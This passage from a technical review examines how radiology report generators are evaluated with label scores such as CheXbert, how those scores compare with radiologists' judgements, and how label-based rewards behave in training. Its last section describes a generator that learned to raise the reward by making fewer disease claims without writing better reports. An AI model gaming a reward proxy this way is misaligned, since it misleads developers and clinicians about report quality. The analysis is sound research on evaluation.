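| Pneumonia | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.750 | 0.781 | 0.817 | 0.473 |
| Atelectasis | 0.998 | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.429 | 0.936 | 0.400 |
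| Consolidation | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.981 | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.214 |
| Edema | 0.993 | 0.888 | 0.962 | 0.765 | 0.796 | 0.207 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.973 | 0.859 | 0.909 | 0.781 | 0.727 | – |
| Lung Opacity | 0.966 | 0.800 | 0.914 | 0.421 | 0.286 | – |
| Pleural Other | 0.850 | 0.592 | 1.000 | – | 0.769 | – |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 0.935 | 0.462 | 0.959 | 0.630 | 0.854 | 0.069 |

The mention F1 in Boston averaged 0.825 over all 14 observations, down from 0.948. The uncertainty F1 fell much further. The labeller marked an enlarged cardiomediastinum as uncertain in 28 reports, but the radiologist did so in only one. The labeller also missed all 14 reports in which the radiologist considered cardiomegaly uncertain. Most of the uncertainty results rest on few cases, since only pneumonia had more than 20 uncertain reports, but every uncertainty F1 that could be compared was lower in Boston.

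CheXpert's rules for detecting uncertainty may be fitted too closely to the way Stanford radiologists write. On Stanford reports, the CheXpert labeller had a higher F1 than NegBio, the older NIH method, on every task and every observation they shared. When Johnson and colleagues compared the two on reports from Boston, giving NegBio CheXpert's phrase list, NegBio had the higher uncertainty F1 on seven of the ten observations tested.

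### CheXbert and a second radiologist

Smit and colleagues tested CheXbert on the same 687 reports. Its average F1 was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the CheXpert labeller. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 0.039 to 0.070.

A second radiologist scored 0.805. Both programs and this radiologist were judged against one other radiologist's labels, so 0.805 measures how closely two experts agree. CheXbert came close to that score, but labels from a panel that discussed its disagreements, as at Stanford, would have been a more reliable standard.

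Of the 9,618 labels in the test (14 for each of 687 reports), CheXbert got only 131 more right than the CheXpert labeller did. It also got 118 more right than the second radiologist, even though the radiologist's average F1 was slightly higher. The two measures can differ in this way because the count includes entries correctly left blank, which do not contribute directly to this F1, and because the F1 is a macro average.

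CheXbert's score of 0.798 does not show that it reads less accurately than the older labeller, which scored 0.948 at Stanford. The Stanford figure measures only whether the labeller noticed a mention, while the 0.798 also depends on the assertion status. The two tests also differ in the hospital, the sampling and the way the radiologists settled the correct answer. On the newer measure, CheXbert scored 0.912 on Stanford reports that the team had held back during training. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team also used those reports to choose the final version of the network.

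CheXbert scored lowest on "Pleural Other", at 0.534, with a wide confidence interval of 0.372 to 0.671. Its next lowest scores were on "No Finding" (0.640), "Lung Lesion" (0.664), "Enlarged Cardiomediastinum" (0.713) and "Lung Opacity" (0.741). It scored highest on "Atelectasis" (0.940), "Pneumothorax" (0.928) and "Pleural Effusion" (0.919). Its largest gains over the CheXpert labeller were on "Pneumonia" (0.151) and "Fracture" (0.120), but it scored slightly lower than that labeller on "Lung Lesion" and "Lung Opacity".

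These differences affect the label scores built on CheXbert. In a macro F1 over 14 observations, the five weakest make up more than a third of the weight. The five observations in the shorter F1-5 are easier for CheXbert to label, with an average of 0.886 in this test, so F1-5 is less affected by labelling errors.

### Labellers built on language models

Abdullah and Kim, in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (2025), trained a small language model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, to produce the 14 labels. On the 687 reports, the model scored 0.901, compared with 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.886 for the CheXpert labeller. The difference from CheXbert was not statistically significant. The model can process far longer texts than CheXbert can, but this helps little with reports this short. When they lengthened the input by adding similar reports, its performance fell.

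*ChestPheNoT*, published in September 2026, tests a newer language model with 3 billion parameters on 685 of the same reports. The model learned its labels from CheXbert and scored lower than CheXbert on these reports. The table shows the results for this collection on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Labeller | Average F1 (Smit and colleagues) | Average F1 (Abdullah and Kim) | F1 for "present" only (*ChestPheNoT*) | F1 for assertion status (*ChestPheNoT*) |
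|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert labeller | 0.743 | 0.886 | 0.836 | 0.782 |
| CheXbert | 0.798 | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.948 |
| Second radiologist | 0.805 | – | – | – |
| Abdullah and Kim's model | – | 0.901 | – | – |
| ChestPheNoT, 3 billion parameters | – | – | 0.842 | 0.898 |

CheXbert has four scores on nearly the same set of reports. The two *ChestPheNoT* measures differ by design, since one pools all the "present" labels and the other covers only entries where the radiologist had recorded a status. The gap between 0.798 and 0.905 is harder to explain, because Abdullah and Kim describe their measure in almost the same terms as Smit and colleagues.

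The most likely explanation for Abdullah and Kim's higher scores is that they also gave credit for correct "not mentioned" labels. They report 0.962 for CheXbert on "Pleural Other", where Smit and colleagues found 0.534. The radiologist recorded that observation in only 27 of the 687 reports, so if "not mentioned" counts as a fourth class, a program that labels every report "not mentioned" scores about 0.94. Abdullah and Kim's comparison between the three labellers may still hold, but their figures do not show that accuracy has risen since 2020.

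The "present" measure is the closest of the four to what a label score uses. CheXbert led the CheXpert labeller on this measure by 4.5 percentage points. General-purpose models given only instructions and one example did worse, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 0.724 and Llama-3.1-8B scoring 0.690. These are small, older models, so their results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### What happens when the labelling conventions change

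*ChestPheNoT* also used two sets of hand labels from *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (2024), covering 350 reports from Boston and 200 from the NIH. Because these labels follow different conventions, *ChestPheNoT* had to combine some categories to compare them with the 14 observations. For example, it merged pneumonia into consolidation and lung opacity.

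CheXbert's F1 for assertion status fell from 0.948 on the original Boston set to 0.669 on the new one, and the CheXpert labeller's fell from 0.782 to 0.433. The change in labelling conventions probably explains more of this drop than unfamiliar writing, which can't explain much because both sets come from the same hospital and share 62 reports. CheXbert was trained on reports labelled under the Stanford conventions, and the radiologist who labelled the 687 reports in the original set followed the same guidelines.

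The change had less effect on how well the systems found which observations were present. On the 350 reports, CheXbert scored 0.801 and ChestPheNoT 0.813, a difference that could be due to chance. On the NIH reports, CheXbert scored 0.826 and ChestPheNoT 0.846, a statistically significant difference. "Uncertain" was the hardest status on all three sets for every system whose results the team broke down by status.

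All these tests measure how well a program assigns a fixed set of labels, and for common observations CheXbert does this about as well as a radiologist. They cannot show whether the labels cover what matters clinically, because the experts had to choose from the same set. No label records a hiatal hernia or the age of a fracture, so missing either does not lower a labeller's score. The reports were also all written by people, so the results may not fully apply to machine-written reports.

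### Agreement with the image

A label score treats the reference report as the truth about the patient. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) examined how well reports and images agree in 500 X-ray examinations from Stanford. Five radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and their majority vote was the standard. Another radiologist labelled only the impression section of each report.

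For the eight observations common enough to analyse, the average F1 between the report labels and the image labels was 0.470 if every "uncertain" label was counted as wrong and 0.561 if every one was counted as right. Radiologists produced both sets of labels, so even a program that read every report perfectly would disagree with the image labels this often.

Agreement was highest for "Support Devices", at 0.863, and lowest for "Enlarged Cardiomediastinum", at 0.208 even on the favourable assumption. The image readers marked enlarged cardiomediastinum as present in 223 examinations where the report reader did not. The team attributes much of this to the instructions, which told the report reader to mark only the most specific condition. The report reader therefore left "Enlarged Cardiomediastinum" blank when marking cardiomegaly, while the image readers judged each observation separately.

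Other disagreements came from clinical practice. In 101 examinations, the image readers saw cardiomegaly but the report labels did not include it. Radiologists in intensive care often leave an enlarged heart out of the report unless it has changed, and sometimes they mention it only in the findings section. In another 65 cases, pleural effusion was in the report labels but not the image labels. Some reports described a "trace residual" effusion because the radiologist had seen an earlier X-ray, which the image readers did not have.

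Such omissions can make a label score penalise a correct statement. If a candidate report mentions an enlarged heart that is visible on the X-ray but missing from the reference, the score counts the mention as a false positive. Scoring against the full report instead of the impression would avoid some of these cases.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) also found poor agreement in the Boston collection. For atelectasis, labels based on the image alone and labels from the reports had a weighted kappa of 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

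### VisualCheXbert

The labeller VisualCheXbert predicts, from the text of a report, what radiologists would mark on the image. To build it, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues trained an image classifier on Stanford X-rays and ran it on the Boston X-rays. They then trained a BERT network to predict the classifier's output from the matching reports. Finally, they used logistic regression to turn the network's probabilities into labels.

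*Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared VisualCheXbert with the other labellers on the 500 Stanford examinations. VisualCheXbert reached a weighted F1 of 0.73 against the image labels. The CheXpert labeller and CheXbert both scored 0.55 when "uncertain" counted as present and 0.50 when it counted as absent, so CheXbert's better reading of the text did not improve its agreement with the image labels.

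Much of VisualCheXbert's advantage comes from correcting consistent differences between reports and images. When the developers applied logistic regression to the CheXpert labeller's output, its weighted F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.70 without rereading the reports. In a similar analysis of the radiologist's report labels, the odds of an enlarged cardiomediastinum on the image were 9.6 times as high when the report was labelled "Cardiomegaly". The developers fitted the regressions on the same 500 examinations, leaving out each one in turn when predicting its labels. The ordinary labellers were not adjusted this way.

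The improvement was also uneven. For "Enlarged Cardiomediastinum", VisualCheXbert scored 0.73 and the next best labeller 0.23, but for pleural effusion it scored 0.65 and CheXbert 0.66. VisualCheXbert can be useful for its intended purpose, labelling X-rays to train an image classifier. It is less suitable for scoring text, because it may mark an observation that the report never states, so a candidate report could receive credit for something it left out.

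### The 2025 audit of public labels

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to check the labels supplied with the Boston and Stanford collections. The radiologists reviewed 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels, and either accepted each image's label or proposed another.

The two radiologists accepted 52% and 59% of the Boston labels, and 49% and 50% of the Stanford labels. They accepted 75% to 85% of the "No Finding" labels, but 20% to 40% of those for pneumothorax and 15% to 45% of those for pneumonia. They disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so some of the disputes reflect images that are hard to read.

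Rafferty and Rajan then checked the original reports wherever at least one radiologist had rejected the label. The report text matched the radiologists' alternative in 61 of 71 disputed Boston cases and 64 of 70 Stanford cases. Rafferty and Rajan attribute many of these cases to extraction errors, especially misread negations. In one example, the label was pneumonia although the report read "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The Boston count may be unreliable because the published categories add up to 74 cases, not 71.

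Taken at face value, these figures mean that the labeller misread the report for about half of the 240 images. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests. On the 687 Boston reports, the radiologist confirmed 94.5% of the labeller's pneumothorax mentions, though these include statements that there was no pneumothorax.

Several features of the audit could have raised the error rate it reported. It gave six labels equal shares of the sample, so error-prone labels counted for more than they would in a random sample. It also presented the "Lung Lesion" label as "Lung Cancer", and the radiologists accepted only 15% to 40% of those labels. A benign nodule is a lung lesion but not a cancer, so some of the rejected labels may have been correct under the labeller's definition. A report can also describe several conditions, so text that supports the radiologist's alternative does not always rule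 out the original label.

Some developers have corrected the labels before using them as a test. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) used Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model, to check labels in the Boston test set against the reports. Three radiologists reviewed the 1,378 labels the model flagged, and a fourth settled their disagreements.

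## Tests against radiologists' judgements of whole reports

A score based on perfectly accurate labels can still be poor, because radiologists care about details that the 14 observations leave out. To test the score, researchers compare its ranking of candidate reports with one based on radiologists' error counts or ratings. In most tests, label scores agree with radiologists only weakly or moderately, and often less than ROUGE-L does, which counts shared words. When researchers construct reports with deliberate differences, label scores do better than ROUGE-L but still fail most of the cases.

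### The collections of judged reports

Three collections supply most of the evidence.

| | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reports | 50 | 208 | 100 |
| Candidates per reference | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Source of the candidates | Radiologists' reports on other patients | Three report-writing systems | Language models |
| What radiologists recorded | Error counts | Error counts | Error counts and a rating from 1 to 5 |
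| Significant errors per candidate | 1.17 | 3.94 | 1.36 |

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, asked six board-certified radiologists to count six kinds of error:

- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier examination that the reference does not make
- an omitted comparison that describes a change

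The radiologists also marked each error as clinically significant or not. They saw only the texts and did not know how the team had chosen the candidates.

Labels can register only the first two kinds of error, and only for the 14 observations.

*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same six categories for RadEvalExpert, which covers 148 findings sections and 60 impressions. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) introduced RadPref, in which three cardiothoracic radiologists rated each candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference). The averages in the last row of the table come from *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026).

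RadEvalX, the smaller collection that Huang and colleagues used, comes from *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* (2023). It contains 100 reports selected from 590 that a single system wrote. The judges used eight error categories, and Huang and colleagues explain that the two extra ones cover uncertainty that the candidate report added or left out.

### The first results on ReXVal

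The ReXVal candidates are unusually close to their references because, for each reference, the team picked the highest-scoring report from the training part of the Boston collection on each of four measures: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. CheXbert similarity is the embedding version of the label score. RadGraph F1 uses a program to extract observations, body parts and the links between them from both texts, then compares the results.

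Yu and colleagues wanted candidate reports good enough for radiologists to pinpoint individual errors. They warn that the collection may therefore not represent generated reports that differ a lot from their references.

One reference report describes low lung volumes, crowded markings of the airways and vessels, and atelectasis at both lung bases. The candidate report selected using BERTScore omits only the crowded markings, while the one selected using RadGraph F1 also omits the atelectasis. Of these two omissions, the 14 labels can capture only the atelectasis.

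In the team's first analysis, in 2022, CheXbert similarity had the lowest agreement of the four metrics with the number of significant errors. Its tau was 0.418, compared with 0.445 for BLEU, 0.459 for RadGraph F1 and 0.496 for BERTScore. (All taus in this section are signed so that higher means better agreement.) Later accounts give somewhat different values. For example, Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, cites about 0.51 to 0.53 for RadGraph F1 and BERTScore.

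In the 2022 analysis, 1,000 resamples of the data gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.416 to 0.421 for CheXbert similarity, which is far too narrow for 50 references. An interval for the average of the 1,000 results would be about that narrow, so the team may have reported the uncertainty of the average instead of the spread of the results. If so, the true interval extends about 0.08 on either side, and the gaps between the four scores could be noise.

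In the 2022 results, however, the candidates selected by CheXbert similarity averaged 0.227 location errors each, twice as many as those selected by BLEU (0.113), and the difference was statistically significant. One would expect this from a score trained on labels that ignore location.

The team also scored five report-writing systems of the time against a baseline that returned a random report from the collection. All five systems beat the baseline on BLEU and RadGraph F1, but not all of them did on CheXbert similarity and BERTScore. The team took this as a weakness of the latter two scores, though some of the systems may have been no better than chance at getting the 14 observations right.

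### The 2026 figures for the four candidate sets

Baharoon and colleagues reanalysed ReXVal in 2026, taking each of the four sets of 50 candidates separately. They computed the older scores with RadEval, the software that Xu and colleagues released with their collection. RadEval's standard CheXbert score is an F1 over the labels. The table gives tau between each score and the number of significant errors, with 95% intervals in brackets.

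| Candidates chosen by | CheXbert | ROUGE-L | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert similarity | 0.46 (0.26 to 0.63) | 0.58 (0.44 to 0.71) | 0.34 (0.21 to 0.46) |
| BERTScore | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.51) | 0.54 (0.37 to 0.70) | 0.35 (0.21 to 0.48) |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.29 (0.08 to 0.48) | 0.54 (0.38 to 0.67) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.28) |
| BLEU | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.40) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.79) | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.43) |

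CheXbert agreed with the radiologists less than ROUGE-L did on every set of candidate reports. The gap was widest on the candidates chosen by BLEU. Ignoring ties, CheXbert ordered about 59 of every 100 pairs of those reports as the radiologists did, and ROUGE-L about 84.

The intervals are wide, and those for CheXbert and ROUGE-L overlap on three of the four sets. They are clearly separate only on the candidates chosen by BLEU. The four sets share the same 50 references, so their results are not independent.

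The published table also seems to be missing some minus signs. It gives one of RadCliQ's other correlations as 0.06 with an interval of 0.11 to 0.28, which does not contain 0.06. CheXbert's lowest interval may therefore start at -0.05, in which case its agreement on that set could be zero.

### Why labels rank close reports poorly

When two reports are nearly identical, labels often cannot capture the remaining errors. A short impression may mention only one or two of the 14 observations, so its F1 can take only a few values, such as 0, 0.67 and 1. Many reports therefore have the same score even though the radiologists counted different numbers of errors in them. ROUGE-L changes with almost every word, so it produces far fewer ties.

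Closeness in labels can't be the whole explanation. If it were the main problem, CheXbert should do worst on the candidates chosen for their CheXbert similarity, but it does best on them.

The test's design is another possible explanation. Each set has only one candidate per reference, so every comparison is between reports on two different patients. A high tau shows that a score can identify the patients whose candidate reports contain more errors. Developers usually need to know whether it can identify the better of two reports on the same patient, which this design doesn't test.

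Long, complicated references are hard to match, so even their best candidates tend to contain more errors. Any score that falls as reports get longer can therefore correlate well with error counts. Corbière and colleagues found that, with all 200 ReXVal candidates pooled, candidate word count alone reached a tau of 0.59 with the total error count, compared with 0.56 for ROUGE-L and 0.49 for BERTScore. Much of ROUGE-L's lead over CheXbert on ReXVal may therefore come from the length and difficulty of the reports.

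### RadCliQ

Yu and colleagues also combined several scores into one, called RadCliQ, by fitting a linear regression to the radiologists' error counts. In the 2022 version,

predicted errors = 1.642 - 0.559*B* - 0.526*G*,

where *B* is the BLEU score and *G* the RadGraph F1, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate with average values on both therefore has 1.642 predicted errors. A later version, which Xu and colleagues describe, also includes BERTScore and CheXbert similarity, so the label score became one of its ingredients.

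In 2022 RadCliQ's tau with the total number of errors was 0.522, higher than for any single score. The team had fitted the formula to the same 200 reports, which favours it, though a formula with only three fitted numbers cannot fit 200 reports very closely. Corbière and colleagues quote a later published value of 0.61, but in the 2026 table RadCliQ reached only 0.12 to 0.35.

Baharoon and colleagues do not explain the drop, and the obvious explanations do not account for it. They used the same reports that RadCliQ's formula had been fitted to, so RadCliQ should have kept its advantage. They counted only significant errors and split the candidates into four sets, but neither change lowered the correlations for ROUGE-L or BERTScore much. ROUGE-L's tau was 0.56 on the pooled reports and 0.54 to 0.67 on the separate sets.

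The more likely cause is the way the software calculated RadCliQ. On two of the four sets, RadCliQ agreed with radiologists less than any of its components (BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert) did. A weighted sum seldom does worse than all of its components when each has the right sign, so the software may have rescaled or combined them differently from the original. Xu and colleagues note that composite scores such as RadCliQ are hard to replicate. Until someone traces the discrepancy, the low figures are weak evidence against RadCliQ.

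### Machine-written candidates

In practice, most candidate reports come from report-writing systems, as they do in RadEvalExpert. There, CheXbert's tau with significant errors was -0.074 (95% interval -0.137 to -0.012), so reports with higher CheXbert scores had a slightly higher number of significant errors.

Pooling reports on different patients may also explain this. Suppose one reference mentions only a small effusion and the candidate describes the chest as normal. The candidate has one error and an F1 of 0. A second reference mentions six of the observations, and its candidate includes five of them but gives the wrong side for three. That candidate has four errors and an F1 of 10/11, or 0.91. The second candidate therefore gets a higher label score than the first despite having more errors.

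The table compares the other scores, using figures that Corbière and colleagues calculated or collected. SRR-BERT is a label score with 55 categories instead of 14.

| Score | ReXVal, total errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | RadPref, total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRR-BERT | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
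| BLEU | 0.35 | -0.03 | 0.36 |
| Number of words in the candidate | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

ROUGE-L has an advantage only on ReXVal. On RadEvalExpert, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEU are almost unrelated to the number of significant errors, and word count agrees better with radiologists' judgements than any score in the table. SRR-BERT does better than ROUGE-L on both RadEvalExpert and RadPref. This suggests that a longer list of labels helps, although SRR-BERT also differs from CheXbert in other ways.

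Corbière and colleagues also compared only candidate reports that shared the same RadEvalExpert reference, which removes differences between patients. In their own runs, agreement with radiologists rose from 0.02 to 0.12 for BLEU, from 0.01 to 0.12 for RadGraph F1, and only from 0.03 to 0.06 for ROUGE-L. SRR-BERT reached 0.17. These values are still low, so pooling reports across patients can explain only part of the disagreement with radiologists.

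Every score in the table except the word count agrees better with radiologists on RadPref. Each pair in the released data has one report by MedGemma, a medical language model, and one by a GPT model. The two reports may differ in style as well as accuracy, so some of a score's agreement with radiologists could reflect style.

### RadJudge and other constructed tests

RadJudge, also by Baharoon and colleagues, consists of 30 constructed cases in 10 categories. Each case has one reference report and several candidate reports, and three cardiothoracic radiologists had to agree on the correct order of the candidates. A score passes if it gives the same order. If the radiologists considered two candidates equivalent, the score must give them values within 0.01 of each other.

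| Category (3 cases each) | CheXbert | ROUGE-L | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Patient context | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal findings | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinical practicality | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Location | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Diagnostic precision | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinical significance | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Partial credit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 30) | 8 | 2 | 8 |

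CheXbert handles paraphrase well because two wordings of the same finding usually receive the same labels, and so the same score. ROUGE-L almost never gives two different wordings scores within 0.01 of each other. Normal findings that one radiologist lists and another leaves out also tend to have little effect on the CheXbert score, because most label scores treat "absent" and "not mentioned" as the same.

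CheXbert also fails on location and measurement, because its labels do not record them. Any score that compares only the two texts cannot account for patient context. For example, calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old but may need follow-up in a 25-year-old. CheXbert is not given the patient's age and has no label for the calcium.

CheXbert's failure on all three cases about false findings is harder to explain, because inventing one of the 12 pathologies normally lowers F1. The invented findings may not have been on CheXbert's list, or the cases may have depended on how serious the findings were.

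RadJudge is too small to show reliably that CheXbert is better than ROUGE-L. CheXbert alone passed eight cases, and ROUGE-L alone passed two in other categories. If the two scores were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Baharoon and colleagues also designed the cases around the principles of their own language-model judge, which passed all 30.

A larger constructed test supports the same conclusion. *ReEvalMed* (2025) contains 400 pairs of reports based on the Boston collection. The candidate report has a clinically significant error in half of the pairs and only a harmless variation in the other half. For each score, *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the cut-off that best balanced accuracy on the two halves. CheXbert then classified 47% of the significant errors and 49% of the harmless variations correctly, compared with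 19% of each for BLEU and 24% of each for BERTScore.

CheXbert did no better than chance, since a score unrelated to clinical significance would get about 50% of each right. BLEU did much worse than chance, again because a dangerous error may change only one word.

### What agreement with radiologists can establish

A score cannot be expected to match radiologists closely if they disagree with one another. For ReXVal, Corbière and colleagues cite a tau of 0.81 between the radiologists' total error counts. For RadPref, they calculated an average tau of 0.89 for total errors and 0.77 for significant errors. The older scores' correlations with radiologists are well below these values, so disagreement among radiologists cannot explain most of the gap.

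Radiologists agree less about significant errors than about errors overall. When radiologists checked 300 candidate CT reports for Corbière and colleagues, their agreement was 0.69 for total errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. An automatic score with a tau of 0.40 against significant errors would be poor on RadPref but as good as a second radiologist on those CT reports.

Radiologists also agree less when the counts are broken down. *ReEvalMed* split the ReXVal counts into twelve and calculated the average correlation between pairs of radiologists for each. On the candidates chosen by BLEU, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert similarity, the values ranged from about -0.06 to 0.55. Such correlations are unstable for rare kinds of error, but the low values are a reason for caution about claims that a score is good at detecting one particular kind of error. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026),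 in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, note that researchers have questioned ReXVal's reliability. They also found that two language-model judges that had done well on ReXVal did much worse on other collections.

The result also depends on what the radiologists are asked to do. When they count errors, a missed pneumothorax has the same weight as any other significant error, but when they rate a report, they decide how much each error matters. Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.487 between RadCliQ and radiologists' quality ratings of paragraphs, higher than the 0.424 for the error-counting method they were testing. They conclude that overall quality is a separate target from the number of errors.

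None of these comparisons shows whether a report is right about the patient, because the radiologists judged the candidate report against the reference report, which is also how label scores are computed.

Developers mostly use label scores to compare systems by their average over thousands of reports. Averaging can make a score that is noisy on single reports useful for comparing systems, but it does not correct for errors that the score always misses. A system that regularly confuses left and right can have the same average CheXbert F1 as one that never does. ReXVal cannot test how well scores rank systems, because its candidates are radiologists' reports. RadEvalExpert covers only three systems, which gives three pairs to rank.

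## Training experiments that use the labels as a reward

When developers use the labels as a reward, each report's score changes the system that wrote it, so the system can learn to raise the score without improving its reports. In most of the experiments below, label rewards raised the label score. But several rewards that ignore the labels also raised it, and radiologists rarely checked whether the reports had improved.

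### How a score can train a generator

Developers first train the generator in the ordinary way, by making it predict each next word of the reference reports. Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

1. The generator writes one or more reports for an X-ray, choosing each word at random according to its current probabilities.
2. A program scores each report against the reference.
3. The program subtracts a baseline, which is roughly the score to expect for that X-ray.
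4. An update makes reports that scored above the baseline more probable and reports that scored below it less probable.

For a sampled report *y* with reward *r*(*y*) and baseline *b*, the update is proportional to

(*r*(*y*) - *b*) ∇ log *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the probability that the generator gives to the report and ∇ log *P*(*y*) is the direction of change that raises it. The reward is only a multiplier, so nobody needs to know how a tiny change in the text would change the score. A labeller made of yes-or-no rules works as well here as any other program.

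The baseline varies between studies. Zhang and colleagues used the score of the summary built from the most probable words, while Liu and colleagues kept a running average of past rewards for each observation. Most recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several reports for the same X-ray. The usual version subtracts the group's mean reward from each report's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four reports have F1 values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, their multipliers are about -1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If all four have the same F1, every multiplier is 0 and the generator learns nothing from that X-ray.

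All this sampling makes training slow. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) needed 7 to 10 hours for one pass through the Boston reports with reinforcement learning, compared with 50 minutes for ordinary training.

The multiplier also applies to the whole report, so if a report has all 14 labels right but mentions a hiatal hernia that isn't there, the update makes that false statement more probable too.

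### CheXpert++ as a differentiable substitute

McDermott and colleagues built CheXpert++, a neural network that imitates the rules, partly so that developers could train models directly through its gradient instead of using the labels as a reward. The rules themselves have no gradient. They trained CheXpert++ on 602,855 sentences from the Boston reports.

CheXpert++ agreed with the rules 99.81% of the time on average, compared with about 91% for always choosing the most common label for each observation. That baseline is high because most sentences do not mention most observations. A clinician reviewed about 500 of the disagreements without knowing which program had produced which label, and preferred CheXpert++ in 60% of them and the rules in 27%.

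McDermott and colleagues proposed training a report generator directly through CheXpert++, without reinforcement learning, but did not test the idea. A differentiable labeller removes one obstacle, but the generator also has to pick one word at each step, and that choice has no gradient. A developer would need to pass the labeller a blend of word probabilities or use some other approximation. The 99.81% agreement between CheXpert++ and the rules was measured on sentences that radiologists wrote. A generator in training may produce stranger text, on which the two could disagree more often.

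### Higher accuracy with fewer diseases reported

Liu and colleagues trained three versions of their system on the Boston reports, one with a word-overlap reward, one with the label reward, and one with both. The word-overlap reward was CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive phrases than to common ones. The table also includes two simple comparisons, one that declares every patient free of disease and one that copies the report of the most similar X-ray in the training set. The F1 column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

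| System | Label accuracy | Micro precision | Micro recall | Micro F1 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 0.828 | – | – | – | – |
| Copy of the nearest report | 0.818 | 0.383 | 0.400 | 0.39 | 0.755 |
| Word-overlap reward | 0.834 | 0.419 | 0.360 | 0.39 | 1.153 |
| Label reward | 0.868 | 0.634 | 0.227 | 0.33 | 0.956 |
| Both rewards | 0.867 | 0.586 | 0.237 | 0.34 | 1.046 |

The label reward raised accuracy from 0.834 to 0.868 and precision from 0.419 to 0.634, but recall fell from 0.360 to 0.227. For every 100 positive labels in the reference reports, the system trained on word overlap made about 86 positive claims, of which 36 were correct, while the system trained on labels made about 36, of which 23 were correct. Precision rose mostly because the system made fewer positive claims, as one would expect from a reward that favours leaving out any disease with a probability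 below one half.

The label reward lowered the system's F1. Even copying the nearest report gave a higher F1, although it was less accurate than declaring every patient healthy. Whether the experiment succeeded therefore depends on whether one judges it by F1 or by accuracy, which the reward was built to increase.

The gains were also concentrated in common observations. Precision rose from 0 to 0.678 for cardiomegaly and from 0.487 to 0.683 for pleural effusion. It fell from 0.081 to 0.039 for pneumothorax and from 0.075 to 0 for pneumonia. On the Open-I reports, where only 5.4% of the labels are positive, accuracy rose only from 0.916 to 0.917, while CIDEr fell by more than half.

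A co-author who had formerly practised as a clinician read a set of the generated reports. The system trained on both rewards usually described effusion, atelectasis and cardiomegaly correctly. But the clinician found serious problems in every system's reports, and could not say whether the system trained on both rewards was better than TieNet, an earlier system that the team had rebuilt for comparison. Neither system described most of the X-ray findings well.

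Tubes and lines were among the system's worst problems. It tended to mention a tracheostomy or endotracheal tube and had trouble identifying chest tubes and some other lines. Yet "Support Devices" had the highest precision of the 14 observations, at 0.880. The label is "present" for any device, so the label-based reward was the same whichever device the system named.

### Better summaries, with and without the labels

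Zhang and colleagues had an easier task, because their system summarised findings that a radiologist had already written. They started with a summariser trained in the ordinary way, then trained it further with a ROUGE-L reward, a label reward or both. They always kept a small amount of ordinary training to protect readability. Their *factual F1* is the macro average over the observations they kept.

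| Further training | Factual F1, Stanford | Factual F1, Rhode Island | ROUGE-L, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.559 | 0.693 | 0.466 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 0.632 | 0.733 | 0.495 |
| Label reward | 0.659 | 0.754 | 0.480 |
| Both | 0.645 | 0.748 | 0.493 |

The label reward gave the highest factual F1 at both hospitals. At Stanford it raised F1 by 0.100 over the baseline, but the ROUGE-L reward, which uses no labels, raised it by 0.073. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the labels. The same labeller computed both the reward and the test score.

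F1 rose here, whereas it had fallen for Liu and colleagues. The difference in input is a likely reason. The summariser works from a radiologist's findings section, which states most of the facts outright, so it seldom has to decide whether to mention a disease that is only 30% likely. A system that works from the X-ray has to do this constantly.

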